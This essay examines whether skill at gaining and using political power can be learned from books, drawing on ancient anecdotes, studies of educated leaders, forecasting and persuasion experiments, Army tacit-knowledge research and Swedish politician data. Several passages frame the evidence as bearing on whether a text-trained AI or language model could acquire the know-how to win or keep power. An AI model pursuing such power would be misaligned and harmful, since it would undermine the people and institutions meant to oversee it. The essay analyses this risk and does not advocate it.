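If political judgment comes only from experience, people who learned politics or generalship from books should do badly in practice. Those who hold this view cite stories that are mostly very old. Plato could not reform the ruler of Syracuse. Machiavelli raised a militia that ran away, and lost his post. Han Fei wrote a famous essay on how hard it is to persuade a king, then died in a king's prison. Zhao Kuo, who knew the military classics by heart, led an army to destruction, and the philosopher Phormio lectured Hannibal on how to be a general. Those who disagree cite Lucullus, Vo Nguyen Giap and Trotsky, who supposedly learned war largely by reading. Several of these stories are partly legend, and some of the men said to have relied on books had more experience than their critics.

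### The failures

The philosopher Phormio is the purest case, because he had no experience of war. In Cicero's *De Oratore*, a dialogue on public speaking, the Roman aristocrat Catulus says that Hannibal's hosts took him to hear Phormio when he was an exile in Ephesus. Phormio spoke for some hours on the duties of a general, and the audience was delighted. Hannibal said he had seen many foolish old men, but never a more foolish one. Catulus tells this as hearsay, and Cicero wrote the dialogue about 140 years after Hannibal's exile. Even if the story is true, Phormio was never given an army, so it shows only that an experienced general had a low opinion of him.

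Catulus wants to discredit Greek teachers of rhetoric who had never seen a trial. The great advocate Antonius agrees that most of their teaching is ridiculous, but he says that a future orator should have "heard and read something", and should copy a good model and practise hard, especially by writing. Experience did not keep these men safe. Hannibal's enemies had driven him out of Carthage. Four years after the imagined conversation, Marius's faction took Rome and had Antonius killed, and Catulus took his own life.

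Zhao Kuo is a better case for the sceptic, because he did command an army. In 260 BC the Chinese states of Qin and Zhao were deadlocked at Changping. The king of Zhao lost patience with his cautious general, Lian Po, and replaced him with Zhao Kuo, the son of a famous commander. The historian Sima Qian, writing about a century and a half later, reports that Zhao Kuo had studied war since boyhood and could out-argue his father, who thought he talked too lightly about a matter of life and death. A minister warned the king that Zhao Kuo could only read his father's books and did not know how to adapt. Zhao Kuo attacked, the Qin general Bai Qi surrounded him, and the army was lost. He is still the standard example of what the Chinese call "discussing war on paper", or armchair strategy.

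But his own mother objected to how he treated his officers and what he did with the king's gold. Sima Qian reports her petition to the king. *Mother of Zhao General Kuo*, a chapter in an ancient collection of women's lives, also reports it and does not mention books. She says that her husband, as a general, personally served food to dozens of people, had hundreds of friends, and gave the king's presents to his officers. Her son received his officers so grandly that none of them dared look up at him. He took the king's gold home and spent his days looking for land to buy. A man with thirty years in the field could have all these faults, and they would lose him his officers' trust, which is a matter of standing rather than know-how.

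It is also unclear how much the choice of general mattered. In *A Study of the Battle of Annihilation at Changping*, Yang Mingyu, a Taiwanese army officer, describes two armies of roughly equal size that had faced each other for three years, and credits the result to Bai Qi's combination of feints, a planned retreat and encirclement. *The Battle of Changping*, a lecture from Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK, points to a cause beyond generalship, a century of reform that had let Qin mobilise its population on an enormous scale, including boys of fifteen for this battle. According to the lecture, the traditional figure of 450,000 Zhao dead may be exaggerated. Even the experienced Lian Po had lost several engagements before he settled behind his walls. He might have held out longer than Zhao Kuo did, but Bai Qi beat nearly everyone he fought. Every account of Zhao Kuo's character also dates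 from after the defeat, when hindsight could have shaped what people remembered predicting.

Han Fei lived a generation later. Sima Qian describes him as a member of the royal family of Han who stammered but wrote well. He studied under the philosopher Xunzi alongside Li Si, who thought himself the less able of the two. Han Fei repeatedly sent memoranda to the king of Han, who ignored them. The king of Qin later read his work and admired it, but when Han Fei arrived in Qin as an envoy, Li Si and another minister persuaded the king that a prince of Han would always serve Han. The king had him arrested, and Li Si sent him poison. Sima Qian laments that a man who could write "The Difficulties of Persuasion" could not escape them himself. In the *Intrigues of the Warring States*, another early collection, Han Fei instead slanders a minister, who defends himself successfully, and the king has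 Han Fei executed. Betrayal by a fellow student also occurs elsewhere in Sima Qian, so it may be a storyteller's pattern.

In either version, Han Fei had already explained the problem in his essay. A rich man's wall collapsed in the rain, and his son and an old neighbour both said that thieves would get in unless he rebuilt it. That night thieves did get in. The family thought the son very clever and suspected the neighbour. Han Fei was in the neighbour's position at the court of Qin, and nothing he could have learned there would have made him a native. Li Si had the same teacher and presumably read much the same books, and he became chancellor of the first unified Chinese empire. After the First Emperor died, Li Si lost a struggle with a palace eunuch, who had him executed.

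The main source for Plato's time in Syracuse is the *Seventh Letter*, which some scholars think is a forgery. In its account, Dion, a relative by marriage of the young tyrant Dionysius II, invited Plato there in about 367 BC to teach the ruler philosophy. Plato found the court full of slander. Within months Dionysius had banished Dion, and a second attempt a few years later went no better. Later writers add that the tyrant's father had once had Plato sold as a slave, but this is not in the letter and may be legend. Plato was trying to improve a ruler rather than become one, and he was a foreign guest with no office and no soldiers. Dion had studied with Plato, but he also had money, relatives in Syracuse and years of experience as an envoy. In 357 he landed in Sicily with a small force and took the city, but three years later a supposed friend had him murdered.

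Machiavelli is a weak example of a strategist who learned from books. He became head of Florence's second chancery in 1498 and spent fourteen years handling military business and going on missions to the king of France, the pope and Cesare Borgia. He wrote *The Prince*, which Oakeshott called a crib, only after losing his post. His plan for a citizen militia did come partly from his reading, because the Roman historians had convinced him that citizens fight better than hired soldiers. Florence adopted the plan in 1506, and the militia helped to retake Pisa in 1509. Three years later it broke when Spanish veterans stormed Prato. The republic fell within weeks, the Medici family returned, and the new government dismissed Machiavelli. It kept his superior, the first chancellor Marcello Virgilio Adriani, who was a professor of classics.

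Matteo Bandello claimed to have watched Machiavelli spend two hours in the sun trying to arrange 3,000 infantry in the formation described in his own book, until the commander Giovanni de' Medici took over and did it in moments with the help of drums. The story may well be true, but Bandello was a fiction writer and published it decades later.

### The successes

Cicero makes an unusually bold claim for reading in the *Academica*, a dialogue on whether knowledge is possible. He writes that Lucullus had spent his youth in the courts and then held a long, peaceful posting in Asia. Lucullus was still a novice in war when the Senate sent him to fight King Mithridates of Pontus, but he spent the voyage questioning experts and reading military history, and was a general by the time he arrived. A mind like his, Cicero writes, "had no need of the unschooled training that is given by experience".

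But Lucullus already had plenty of military experience. Plutarch's life of Lucullus says that he often showed courage and understanding as a young officer in the Marsic War, some fifteen years earlier. The general Sulla then relied on him constantly for important business. Lucullus ran the mint that paid for much of an earlier war against Mithridates, and when an enemy fleet cut Sulla off from supplies, he went to Egypt and Libya to find ships. Even on Cicero's account, half of what he did on the voyage was to question people who had been in battle, which was an apprenticeship of a sort, compressed into a few weeks.

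Cicero had a motive for exaggerating. The same passage answers Romans who thought Greek philosophy unsuitable for statesmen, and Lucullus was his best example of a statesman who loved it. Twenty years earlier, in 66 BC, Cicero had needed the opposite theory when he was urging the Romans to give Pompey the command against Mithridates. His speech praises Pompey for going straight from school to his father's camp and for learning war through his own commands rather than other people's precepts. The Dickinson College Commentaries' *The perfect general, Pompey the kid, and Mr. Experience* discusses this passage. Cicero also says a great general needs military knowledge, courage, authority and good fortune, and a book could try to teach only the first of these. Lucullus won his battles, but his troops eventually refused to follow him, and his enemies at Rome held up his triumph for three years.

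Vo Nguyen Giap, who commanded the Vietnamese forces that defeated France, is a more recent example. He had been a history teacher and journalist and had read a good deal about Napoleon, but he had never attended a military academy. In December 1944 he took charge of a unit of 34 fighters, which attacked two small French posts. In 1951 he lost thousands of men in premature attacks on the Red River Delta. In January 1954 he called off an assault on Dien Bien Phu that was almost ready to start, because he doubted it would succeed, and spent weeks moving his guns into better positions. He also had Chinese advisers. His reading may have helped him begin, but by the time he won at Dien Bien Phu later that year, he had commanded through a whole war and learned from his own mistakes. He was less successful inside his own party, where rivals gradually pushed him aside.

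Trotsky had even less time to learn. When he became the Soviet commissar for war in March 1918, he had seen war only as a newspaper correspondent, mostly in the Balkans. Within three years the Red Army had won the civil war, partly because he had recruited tens of thousands of the tsar's former officers, who supplied much of its professional know-how. Trotsky organised the army, made speeches and was willing to have deserters shot. He also had long political experience, having led the St Petersburg workers' council in 1905 and helped to direct the seizure of power in 1917. Even so, he lost the struggle to succeed Lenin to Stalin, who was also a reader. Stalin owned about 25,000 books, pamphlets and periodicals, according to Geoffrey Roberts's *Stalin's Library* (2022), and wrote in the margins of hundreds of them.

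Of these people, only Phormio and perhaps Zhao Kuo relied on books alone, and Phormio never commanded anyone. The others combined reading with practice or advice from people who had practised. There is no clear case of anyone reaching the top by reading alone, which slightly supports the sceptic. But hardly anyone tries, so the lack of successes is not surprising.

### Why the stories prove little

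Even accurate stories would be poor evidence, because of how people come to be in them.

People often write about power because they have lost it or never had it. Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* on his farm after his dismissal, and Sima Qian says that Han Fei wrote his essays after his king ignored him. Successful politicians are usually too busy to write theory. Cicero says in the *Academica* that while he had official duties he wrote only on public business, and he opens *De Oratore* by envying earlier statesmen who could stay in public life without danger or retire with dignity. In these cases the failure came before the book, so the book cannot have caused it.

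The list of failures is also a particularly bad guide to a system that learns by reading, because it consists mostly of people who wrote about strategy or taught it. Readers who didn't write about it are easy to overlook. Stalin may have learned as much from books as Machiavelli did, but nobody thinks of him as a theorist because he left no treatise on how to outmanoeuvre one's colleagues.

The larger problem is that nearly everyone who seeks power fails to get it or keep it. Even Bai Qi, the victor of Changping, quarrelled with his king, who ordered him to kill himself. A list of famous names therefore can't show whether book-learning helps or hurts, because that requires comparing success rates.

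Suppose that 1,000 ambitious people seek power, that 100 of them are bookish, and that everyone has a 2 per cent chance of success. Reading makes no difference in this case, but on average 18 of the 20 winners will not be bookish, and an observer who looks only at the winners may conclude that books are useless or worse. If reading instead doubles a person's chance to 4 per cent, on average 4 bookish people and 18 others will succeed. Despite this large advantage, more than four fifths of the winners are still not bookish, and 96 of the 100 bookish people fail.

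Unequal records make the problem worse. Suppose again that reading makes no difference, but that people remember all the winners, half of the bookish losers, because they left writings behind, and one in fifty of the other losers.

| | Bookish | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Seek power | 100 | 900 |
| Succeed | 2 | 18 |
| Fail | 98 | 882 |
| Fail and are remembered | 49 | about 18 |

A historian who knew only the remembered people would find that about half of the practical ones had succeeded, compared with 2 of the 51 bookish ones. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real bias. Nobody tells stories about the thousands of ambitious courtiers who never read anything and failed, which makes bookish strategists look worse by comparison, as they do in the traditional stories.

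Getting the true rates would help, though the numbers would still be small. If every bookish person has a 2 per cent chance of winning, a group of 100 will produce 4 or more winners about one time in seven by luck alone. Bookish people also tend to come from richer families, so a difference in rates might be due to money.

### Leaders with degrees

Social scientists have tried to do better by studying leaders' education, which biographies usually record. Such studies can include hundreds of leaders, both successful and unsuccessful. But a country's fortunes may influence who comes to lead it. For example, voters in a crisis might elect a professor, who would then preside over a slump that somebody else had caused.

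In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) partly avoid this problem by looking at leaders who died naturally or became terminally ill in office. The timing of these departures does not depend on the economy, so if growth changes afterwards, the change of leader is a plausible cause. Their data cover more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004. The blog Roving Bandit (2011) quotes the main result, which is that annual growth fell by an average of 0.713 percentage points after the departure of a leader with a postgraduate qualification, but by only 0.05 points after the departure of a leader without one. A loss of 0.7 points a year would leave an economy about 7 per cent smaller after a decade than it would have been.

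That is a large effect, and it needs some caution. The timing of these deaths is random, but countries whose leaders have doctorates may differ from others in ways that make a sudden change of leader more harmful. Few leaders with postgraduate degrees die in office, so a handful of unusual cases could move the average. Growth is also a noisy measure of what a leader does. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), William Easterly and Steven Pennings estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. They call average growth during a leader's tenure "largely useless" as a measure of that leader's contribution. Averaging removes some of this noise, but it takes a lot of leaders.

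Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu reached a different conclusion in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016). They looked in three places for evidence on whether university graduates make better leaders.

- Across countries, they used leadership changes whose timing was effectively random, much as Besley and colleagues had done. Graduates did not govern more prosperous nations.
- In the US Congress, they compared members who had narrowly won their seats. In a very close race the winner is almost a matter of chance, so districts that barely elected a graduate should resemble those that barely rejected one. The graduates did not get more legislation passed or do better at later elections.
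- In Brazil, the federal government had chosen municipalities by lottery for audits of their spending, so the auditors were not just visiting mayors they already suspected. Mayors with degrees were no less likely to be corrupt.

Overall, the graduates did about the same as the non-graduates or worse. The two studies can both be right, because one compares leaders with and without a postgraduate qualification and the other compares leaders with and without a college degree. A doctorate might help a leader where a first degree does not. But Carnes and Lupu looked at more kinds of performance and found no benefit in any of them, so it is risky to rely heavily on the growth figures. Their design also has a limit, because a close election makes the choice between two candidates nearly random, but the graduate and the non-graduate may still differ in wealth, occupation and much else.

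Most of these outcomes concern governing well, and Stalin's career showed that this is different from gaining or keeping power. A leader who channels money to a few generals may last longer than one who builds roads, though growth will suffer. The most relevant result in Carnes and Lupu for the argument about AI is that a degree brought no advantage in elections.

Other evidence on winning office points the other way. *Do voters prefer educated candidates?* examined head-to-head contests for the US House from 2002 to 2012 and found that better-educated candidates won more votes. This is compatible with Carnes and Lupu, who followed people already in office after close races. But the advantage need not come from skill. The study raises the possibility that voters take education as a sign of quality, or that educated candidates have better access to campaign money. Besley and Reynal-Querol's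 *Do democracies select more educated leaders?* examined more than 1,400 leaders from 1848 to 2004 and found that democracies were around 20 per cent more likely to select highly educated ones. If book-learning simply made people better at seizing power, it is not obvious why it should help so much less where there are no elections. It seems more likely that the people who choose leaders value a degree.

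A degree is a crude measure of learning from books. It indicates some years of reading, and probably some ability and persistence. But it also brings a title that impresses strangers and classmates who will later hold powerful positions, and it often reflects parents who could pay. *Elite Education and Legislative Effectiveness* (2020), a working paper on the US Congress, describes the link between lawmakers' backgrounds and their later performance as unclear. Much of what students read also has nothing to do with power. These studies count a doctorate in chemistry but would not count the evenings Giap spent studying Napoleon.

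The uneducated leaders also had access to books, and the educated ones had practical experience too. By the time anyone runs a country, they have spent decades among other people, and usually many years in politics or an army. The studies therefore estimate what some extra schooling adds to extensive practice. No historical study can measure what reading would do for someone with no practice, because no such person has ever led a country.

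## Does political experience produce measurable skill?

If politicians learn something from experience that books leave out, veterans should outperform beginners at some task that an outsider can score. Researchers have tested a few such tasks, and experience helped much less than practitioners would probably expect. But politicians may be skilled at tasks that are harder to score.

### When intuition deserves trust

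In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out when experience should help. Kahneman had spent decades demonstrating errors in human judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they agreed most of the time.

Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation calls up a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Skilled intuition therefore requires an environment with valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next, even if the expert cannot name them. The expert must also have had a chance to learn these cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced commander has been to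 enough fires to learn the signs. A stock picker gets plenty of practice but has no valid cues to learn, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have moved the price.

Cues can be valid even when the outcome is uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as environments with valid cues because the best moves reliably improve the odds. But people can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

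Experts cannot tell from their own confidence whether an intuition reflects real skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain about them. The same person may also have real skill at one task and none at a closely related one. An auditor, for example, may be good at judging a firm's accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud. So it is better to ask whether political experience produces skill at a particular task than whether it produces skill in general.

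Counting votes seems to meet both conditions. Members who are about to desert their party probably behave in ways that a colleague can learn to recognise, and the whip soon sees from the roll call who deserted. By the late 1990s, House whips were getting this feedback dozens of times a year.

One-to-one bargaining is a mixed case. The cues are probably fairly regular, and the other person's reaction comes within seconds. But a negotiator learns only whether the other side agreed, and seldom learns what it would have settled for. Suppose a senator would have sold his vote for a bridge, and the whip gives him a bridge and an airport. The whip goes home pleased and more convinced than ever that generosity works. Someone who bargains with the same people for years may eventually hear the truth from one of them. (These judgments about counting and bargaining are inferences from the two conditions,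 since Kahneman and Klein do not discuss either task.)

Political consultants get much worse feedback on campaign messages. A consultant who writes a leaflet sees the election result, which depends on many other things, but never sees how the same voters would have reacted to a different leaflet. Long-range forecasters get even worse feedback, because the answer arrives years later, when they may have forgotten the question. Kahneman and Klein think long-range forecasting has almost no valid cues. They ask the reader to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, in which case the twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

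### Forecasting world events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert political forecasting, which lasted almost twenty years. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions on questions such as whether inflation would rise or open war would break out in Korea. According to Jason Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, forecasters divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

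On average, the experts' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Neither years of experience nor access to classified information made a difference. The latter result suggests that the forecasters were not held back by a lack of secret information.

Style of thinking did matter. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's labels "hedgehog" and "fox" for two kinds of thinker. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything, often called an outcome certain or impossible, and did worse than random guessing. Foxes drew on many sources, hedged, and changed direction mid-argument. They beat random guessing and sometimes beat the simple rule, though not by much.

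The comparison with random guessing is a harder test for experts than it sounds. Jason Collins's review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers. A random guesser could not, for example, predict that an economy would grow by a million per cent. Experts would presumably have beaten random guessing easily on easier questions, and even on Tetlock's questions they did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. However, Caplan's objection does not explain why experts did worse than the simple rule, which was tested on the same questions.

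More recent work suggests that some long-range political outcomes are easier to predict than others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about how slow-changing subjects would develop over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. A nuclear programme takes years and leaves signs that specialists can learn to interpret. Border changes may depend more on sudden collapses of the sort that hardly anyone foresaw in 1988.

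This evidence may tell us only a limited amount about political skill, because Tetlock's experts mostly studied politics or reported on it, which made them closer to Ryle's good advisers than to people who win power. Practitioners can also often avoid the kind of question he asked. Lyndon Johnson needed to know how a senator would vote on Thursday, not who would govern Korea in ten years, and if he didn't like the answer he could go and change it. Gardner and Tetlock note that weather forecasters judge their own reliability unusually well because they make explicit predictions and soon learn whether they were right, but that their forecasts are no better than chance beyond a week. A good whip may similarly be able to predict votes a few days ahead but not much further.

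The results do weaken one common picture of the statesman as someone whose long experience lets him see where events are heading. That ability would be very valuable to anyone seeking power. If experience produced it, some sign of it should have appeared in the 28,000 predictions.

### Choosing what to say to voters

Persuading the public is closer to a politician's daily work. Campaigns pay consultants well for advice on messages, and one would expect consultants with years of experience to know which messages work.

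Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested this in two stages in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024). They first collected 172 written messages on 21 issues, such as cancelling student debt and increasing border security. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the sources included advocacy groups' voter guides and prominent politicians' social media accounts. One message told readers that a Gallup poll had found 66 per cent support for legalising marijuana. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three of the issues or no messages, then asked for their opinions. They estimated how far each message had moved people by comparing the groups' answers.

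In the second stage, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted these effects. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, and 91 per cent of them said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the size of the effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Highly experienced practitioners did no better than the rest, and neither did people who considered themselves experts on the issue.

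This is strong evidence against a particular kind of political instinct, but the test may understate practitioners' skill. Someone had already chosen to use every message in it. Professionals may be good at rejecting terrible messages, and a test that contains few of them doesn't measure that skill. The messages were also plain text for strangers to read, so the test couldn't measure other things a consultant might know, such as which candidate can deliver a line or which line will provoke an opponent into a blunder.

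The measured effects are also imprecise. The survey produced 67,215 observations, or fewer than 400 per message, so some messages probably looked effective by chance. This imprecision would lower even a perfect forecaster's score, but it cannot explain why veterans did no better than novices, because the researchers scored everyone against the same estimates.

Other studies have found more evidence of expert skill. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' willingness to wear masks. Academics and behavioural science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, though every group overestimated the effects. *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts about ways of strengthening Americans' democratic attitudes. Practitioners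 were better at identifying the interventions that worked, and academics at identifying those that did not. These results may differ from Broockman's because behavioural scientists regularly see measured effects in the experiments they read and run, while most campaign consultants have had only election results to learn from.

Campaigns can now get better feedback. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. A campaign with such results can use whichever advertisement did best, but it is less clear that studying the results would give anyone an instinct for which advertisement will work next. According to Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the usual ways of sorting messages, such as by tone, do not predict which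 will persuade. If so, more practice would not help much, because the cues are weak.

Predicting which slogans will work is a weak example of tacit knowledge for the sceptical argument. A consultant with twenty years' experience cannot guess this reliably, so a machine that also cannot is at no disadvantage. A newcomer who can afford a survey experiment learns more from its results than the consultant learned on the job.

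### What the Army learned by asking

In the 1990s the US Army funded an attempt by researchers at Yale and West Point to measure tacit knowledge directly. One of them, the psychologist Robert Sternberg, had argued for years that practical intelligence differs from academic intelligence. The researchers wanted to know what good officers understand about leading people that the Army does not teach them. Much of what the officers described was political in the everyday sense, such as handling a difficult boss or breaking up a clique, although military command is not politics.

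Horvath, Forsythe and colleagues (1994), in *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership*, began by interviewing 81 officers who led platoons, companies or battalions. Three or four platoons make up a company, and about five companies make up a battalion of roughly 700 soldiers. The interviewers asked each officer for a story about an experience that had taught them something about leadership.

One battalion commander in military intelligence found that his technical specialists wielded unofficial power because they stayed in the same jobs through many tours and the unit could not work without them. He had learned to look for points in the workflow where one person could hold everything up. He had also learned several ways to reduce the specialists' power, such as training younger soldiers faster, redesigning the work to bypass the troublesome experts, or blocking their reenlistment.

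The researchers wrote such lessons as rules with conditions. In their example, if an officer has bad news for the boss, it is Monday morning, rain cancelled the boss's golf game the day before, and the boss's staff seem wary, then the officer should wait to deliver the news. Many of the lessons were about things the Army's official doctrine hardly covered, including how to influence superiors and how to pass on an unpopular order.

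The team then turned the lessons into written tests. A second report, *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership* (Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues, 1998), describes a question about a battalion commander who takes out his anger on whoever brings him bad news. The officer taking the test rates several responses from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good), including bringing a solution along with every problem and telling the commander as little as possible. The score depends on how close the officer's ratings are to the average from a group of officers whom the Army had singled out as outstanding, not to an official answer.

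The researchers gave the tests to 562 officers in 44 battalions and asked officers in the same units to rate one another's effectiveness as leaders. The table shows the statistically significant correlations between test scores and ratings. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Officers tested | Ratings by superiors | Ratings by peers | Ratings by subordinates |
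|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon leaders | 368 | 0.14 to 0.20 | None | Not collected |
| Company commanders | 163 | None | 0.19 and 0.20 | None |
| Battalion commanders | 31 | 0.42 | Not collected | None |

These correlations are small. With a correlation of 0.20, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen officers would also have the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation of 0.42 is larger, but it comes from only 24 battalion commanders, so the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. Each group also received several kinds of rating, and only six of the 21 comparisons were significant.

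Hedlund and colleagues report that their tacit knowledge tests predicted effectiveness better than verbal reasoning or experience did, which is true overall but needs qualifying on both counts. Among platoon leaders, a test of verbal analogies predicted superiors' ratings of how well they got tasks done slightly better than the tacit knowledge test did (0.16 against 0.14), though the tacit test still added something after the researchers allowed for verbal ability. Among company commanders, those with higher verbal scores got lower ratings from their peers and subordinates. The researchers found no relationship between ratings and months in the current job, which averaged about seven for platoon leaders, but a difference of a few months in one post is a poor test of whether officers learn anything over a career. The researchers had themselves built the tests from items that experienced officers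 and novices rated differently.

Other psychologists have objected to the wider programme behind these tests. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued in 1993 that what Sternberg's group called tacit knowledge was ordinary job knowledge, which more intelligent people acquire faster. Linda Gottfredson argued in 2003 that the evidence did not support a practical intelligence separate from general intelligence. Officers are also a selected group, and when everyone in a sample is fairly intelligent, differences in intelligence will seem to matter less than they do in the general population.

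The scoring raises a further doubt, because officers do well on the test by agreeing with people the Army has promoted and get good ratings by impressing such people. The test may partly measure how well someone has absorbed the Army's opinions about leadership, whether or not those opinions are correct. Knowing those opinions is still useful to someone trying to rise in the Army, and is close to what Harry Collins means by collective knowledge.

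Even so, the project's results conflict with the view that tacit knowledge cannot be put into words. The researchers defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that comes from personal experience, guides action, and gets little support from formal training. The officers had plenty of it and could state it when interviewed. Most of their statements were not in Army doctrine before 1994, but since then anyone, including a language model, has been able to read them in the appendix of a public report.

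Interviews cannot collect knowledge that people are unable to put into words, so the officers may have described only the easier part of what they knew. The missing knowledge could help explain the low correlations, but so could error in the ratings, because superiors and peers often disagreed about the same officer. Among platoon leaders, their overall ratings correlated at only 0.39, so no test could have predicted both very well.

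Kahneman and Klein describe a case that partly answers this worry. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers took them back through particular cases and asked what they had noticed, rather than asking for their rules. This produced a list of cues, some not yet in the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and turned it into a course for beginners. The nurses' knowledge had been tacit in a stronger sense than the officers', but it had gone unrecorded mainly because nobody had asked in the right way.

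Politicians would be harder to interview than nurses, who have no reason to hide how they spot an infection. A whip who explains how he reads his colleagues will find them harder to read.

### Are successful politicians unusually clever?

We can also learn what politics demands by looking at who succeeds in it. Most countries have no good measure of politicians' abilities apart from education, but Sweden has one because for decades it tested nearly all its young men for military service. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked these test results to records of everyone who stood for parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010.

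The army tested most of the men at 18, and the tests included reasoning with words, numbers and shapes. Psychologists also interviewed those who did reasonably well and scored their potential as leaders on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. The scores cover men born between 1951 and 1980, but no women.

Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and members of parliament 0.84. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the typical mayor did better than about three men in four, and the typical member of parliament better than about four in five. They were bright but not exceptionally so. Mayors matched the chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees but scored below lawyers and academic social scientists. Doctors had the highest scores of the professions compared. Academic economists and political scientists came just behind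 them, but had some of the lowest leadership scores.

The comparison with doctors does not establish that winning office depends on something other than intellect. Swedish universities admit students on their school grades, so medicine selects directly for the kind of ability that written tests measure, while town councils have no such entry requirement. Doctors' scores reflect how hard it is to get into medical school, and may be weak evidence of what the work needs.

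Politicians' scores also depend on who wants the job. Almost all Swedish councillors do the work in their spare time for very little money, and many clever people can earn more doing other work. Dal Bó and colleagues found that leading local politicians were more able where mayors' pay was higher relative to local earnings. Raising pay further might make the average mayor cleverer without changing what winning requires.

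It is fairer to compare people who have all chosen to stand for office. Among them, scores rise from candidates who failed to win a seat, to councillors, to mayors, to members of parliament. Parties also tend to put their abler candidates higher on the ballot, and in Sweden ballot position largely decides who is elected. Family connections do not explain much of this, since politicians also scored well above their brothers. On the cognitive test, the gap between politicians and their brothers was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

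But if parties chose mayors mainly for cognitive ability, mayors should score far higher than they do. The average Swedish council has about 45 members, and the largest party in the ruling coalition picks the mayor. Suppose that party has 15 councillors and always picks the one with the highest score. If councillors' scores vary about as much as other people's, the average mayor would score at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average councillor. Mayors actually score 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and their lead over councillors is smaller still, because councillors also score above the average man. So something besides test scores largely determines which elected councillors become mayor.

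That something need not be political know-how. Many councillors have careers they would not give up to become a full-time mayor, and others may lack seniority or friends in the party. Dal Bó and colleagues also calculated how much each person earned compared with others of similar age, education and line of work in the same municipality, excluding any time as a full-time politician. Mayors were one standard deviation above the population on this measure, and members of parliament were 1.4 above. Both gaps are larger than those in cognitive score. Whatever employers had been paying these people extra for, beyond their schooling, seems to be useful in politics too. It could be social skill, energy or ambition, but there is no way to tell which from the tax records.

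None of these figures shows that politicians learn anything from experience, because the men took the tests before their careers began. To measure what experience adds, researchers would need to score the same politicians on the same task early and late in their careers. The archived whip counts might allow this, if enough of them record who questioned each member. Researchers could check whether assistant whips predicted their colleagues' votes more accurately in their tenth year than in their first. They would also have to separate the whips who foresaw a vote from those who changed it.

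## Is good timing a skill or luck?

People in power constantly have to decide when to act, which neither Tetlock's forecasters nor the consultants who guessed at campaign messages had to do. The same bill can pass in March and fail in June, and a revolt that fails one year can bring down a government the next. If some people can sense the right moment without being able to say how, timing may be the sort of tacit knowledge that a text-trained system would lack. But there is no such knowledge if their good timing is mostly luck.

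### The case for skill

Greek teachers of rhetoric used the word *kairos* for the right moment, or for what suits it. In *Against the Sophists*, written around 390 BC when he was opening a school in Athens, Isocrates contrasts speaking with spelling. The letters of the alphabet never change, but a speech is good only if it has "fitness for the occasion", so a speech that worked once may be wrong the next time. He complains that rival teachers apply "hard and fast rules" to a creative process.

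Isocrates thought a teacher could help students learn good timing. He says that they need aptitude, must learn the different kinds of discourse and must practise using them, while the teacher explains the principles as exactly as possible. He was also advertising his own lessons, so he had reason to present the subject as both difficult and teachable. But his career makes it harder to argue that kairos, or good timing, comes only from being present. He had a weak voice and dreaded crowds, so he wrote speeches for people to read, and his pupils studied them.

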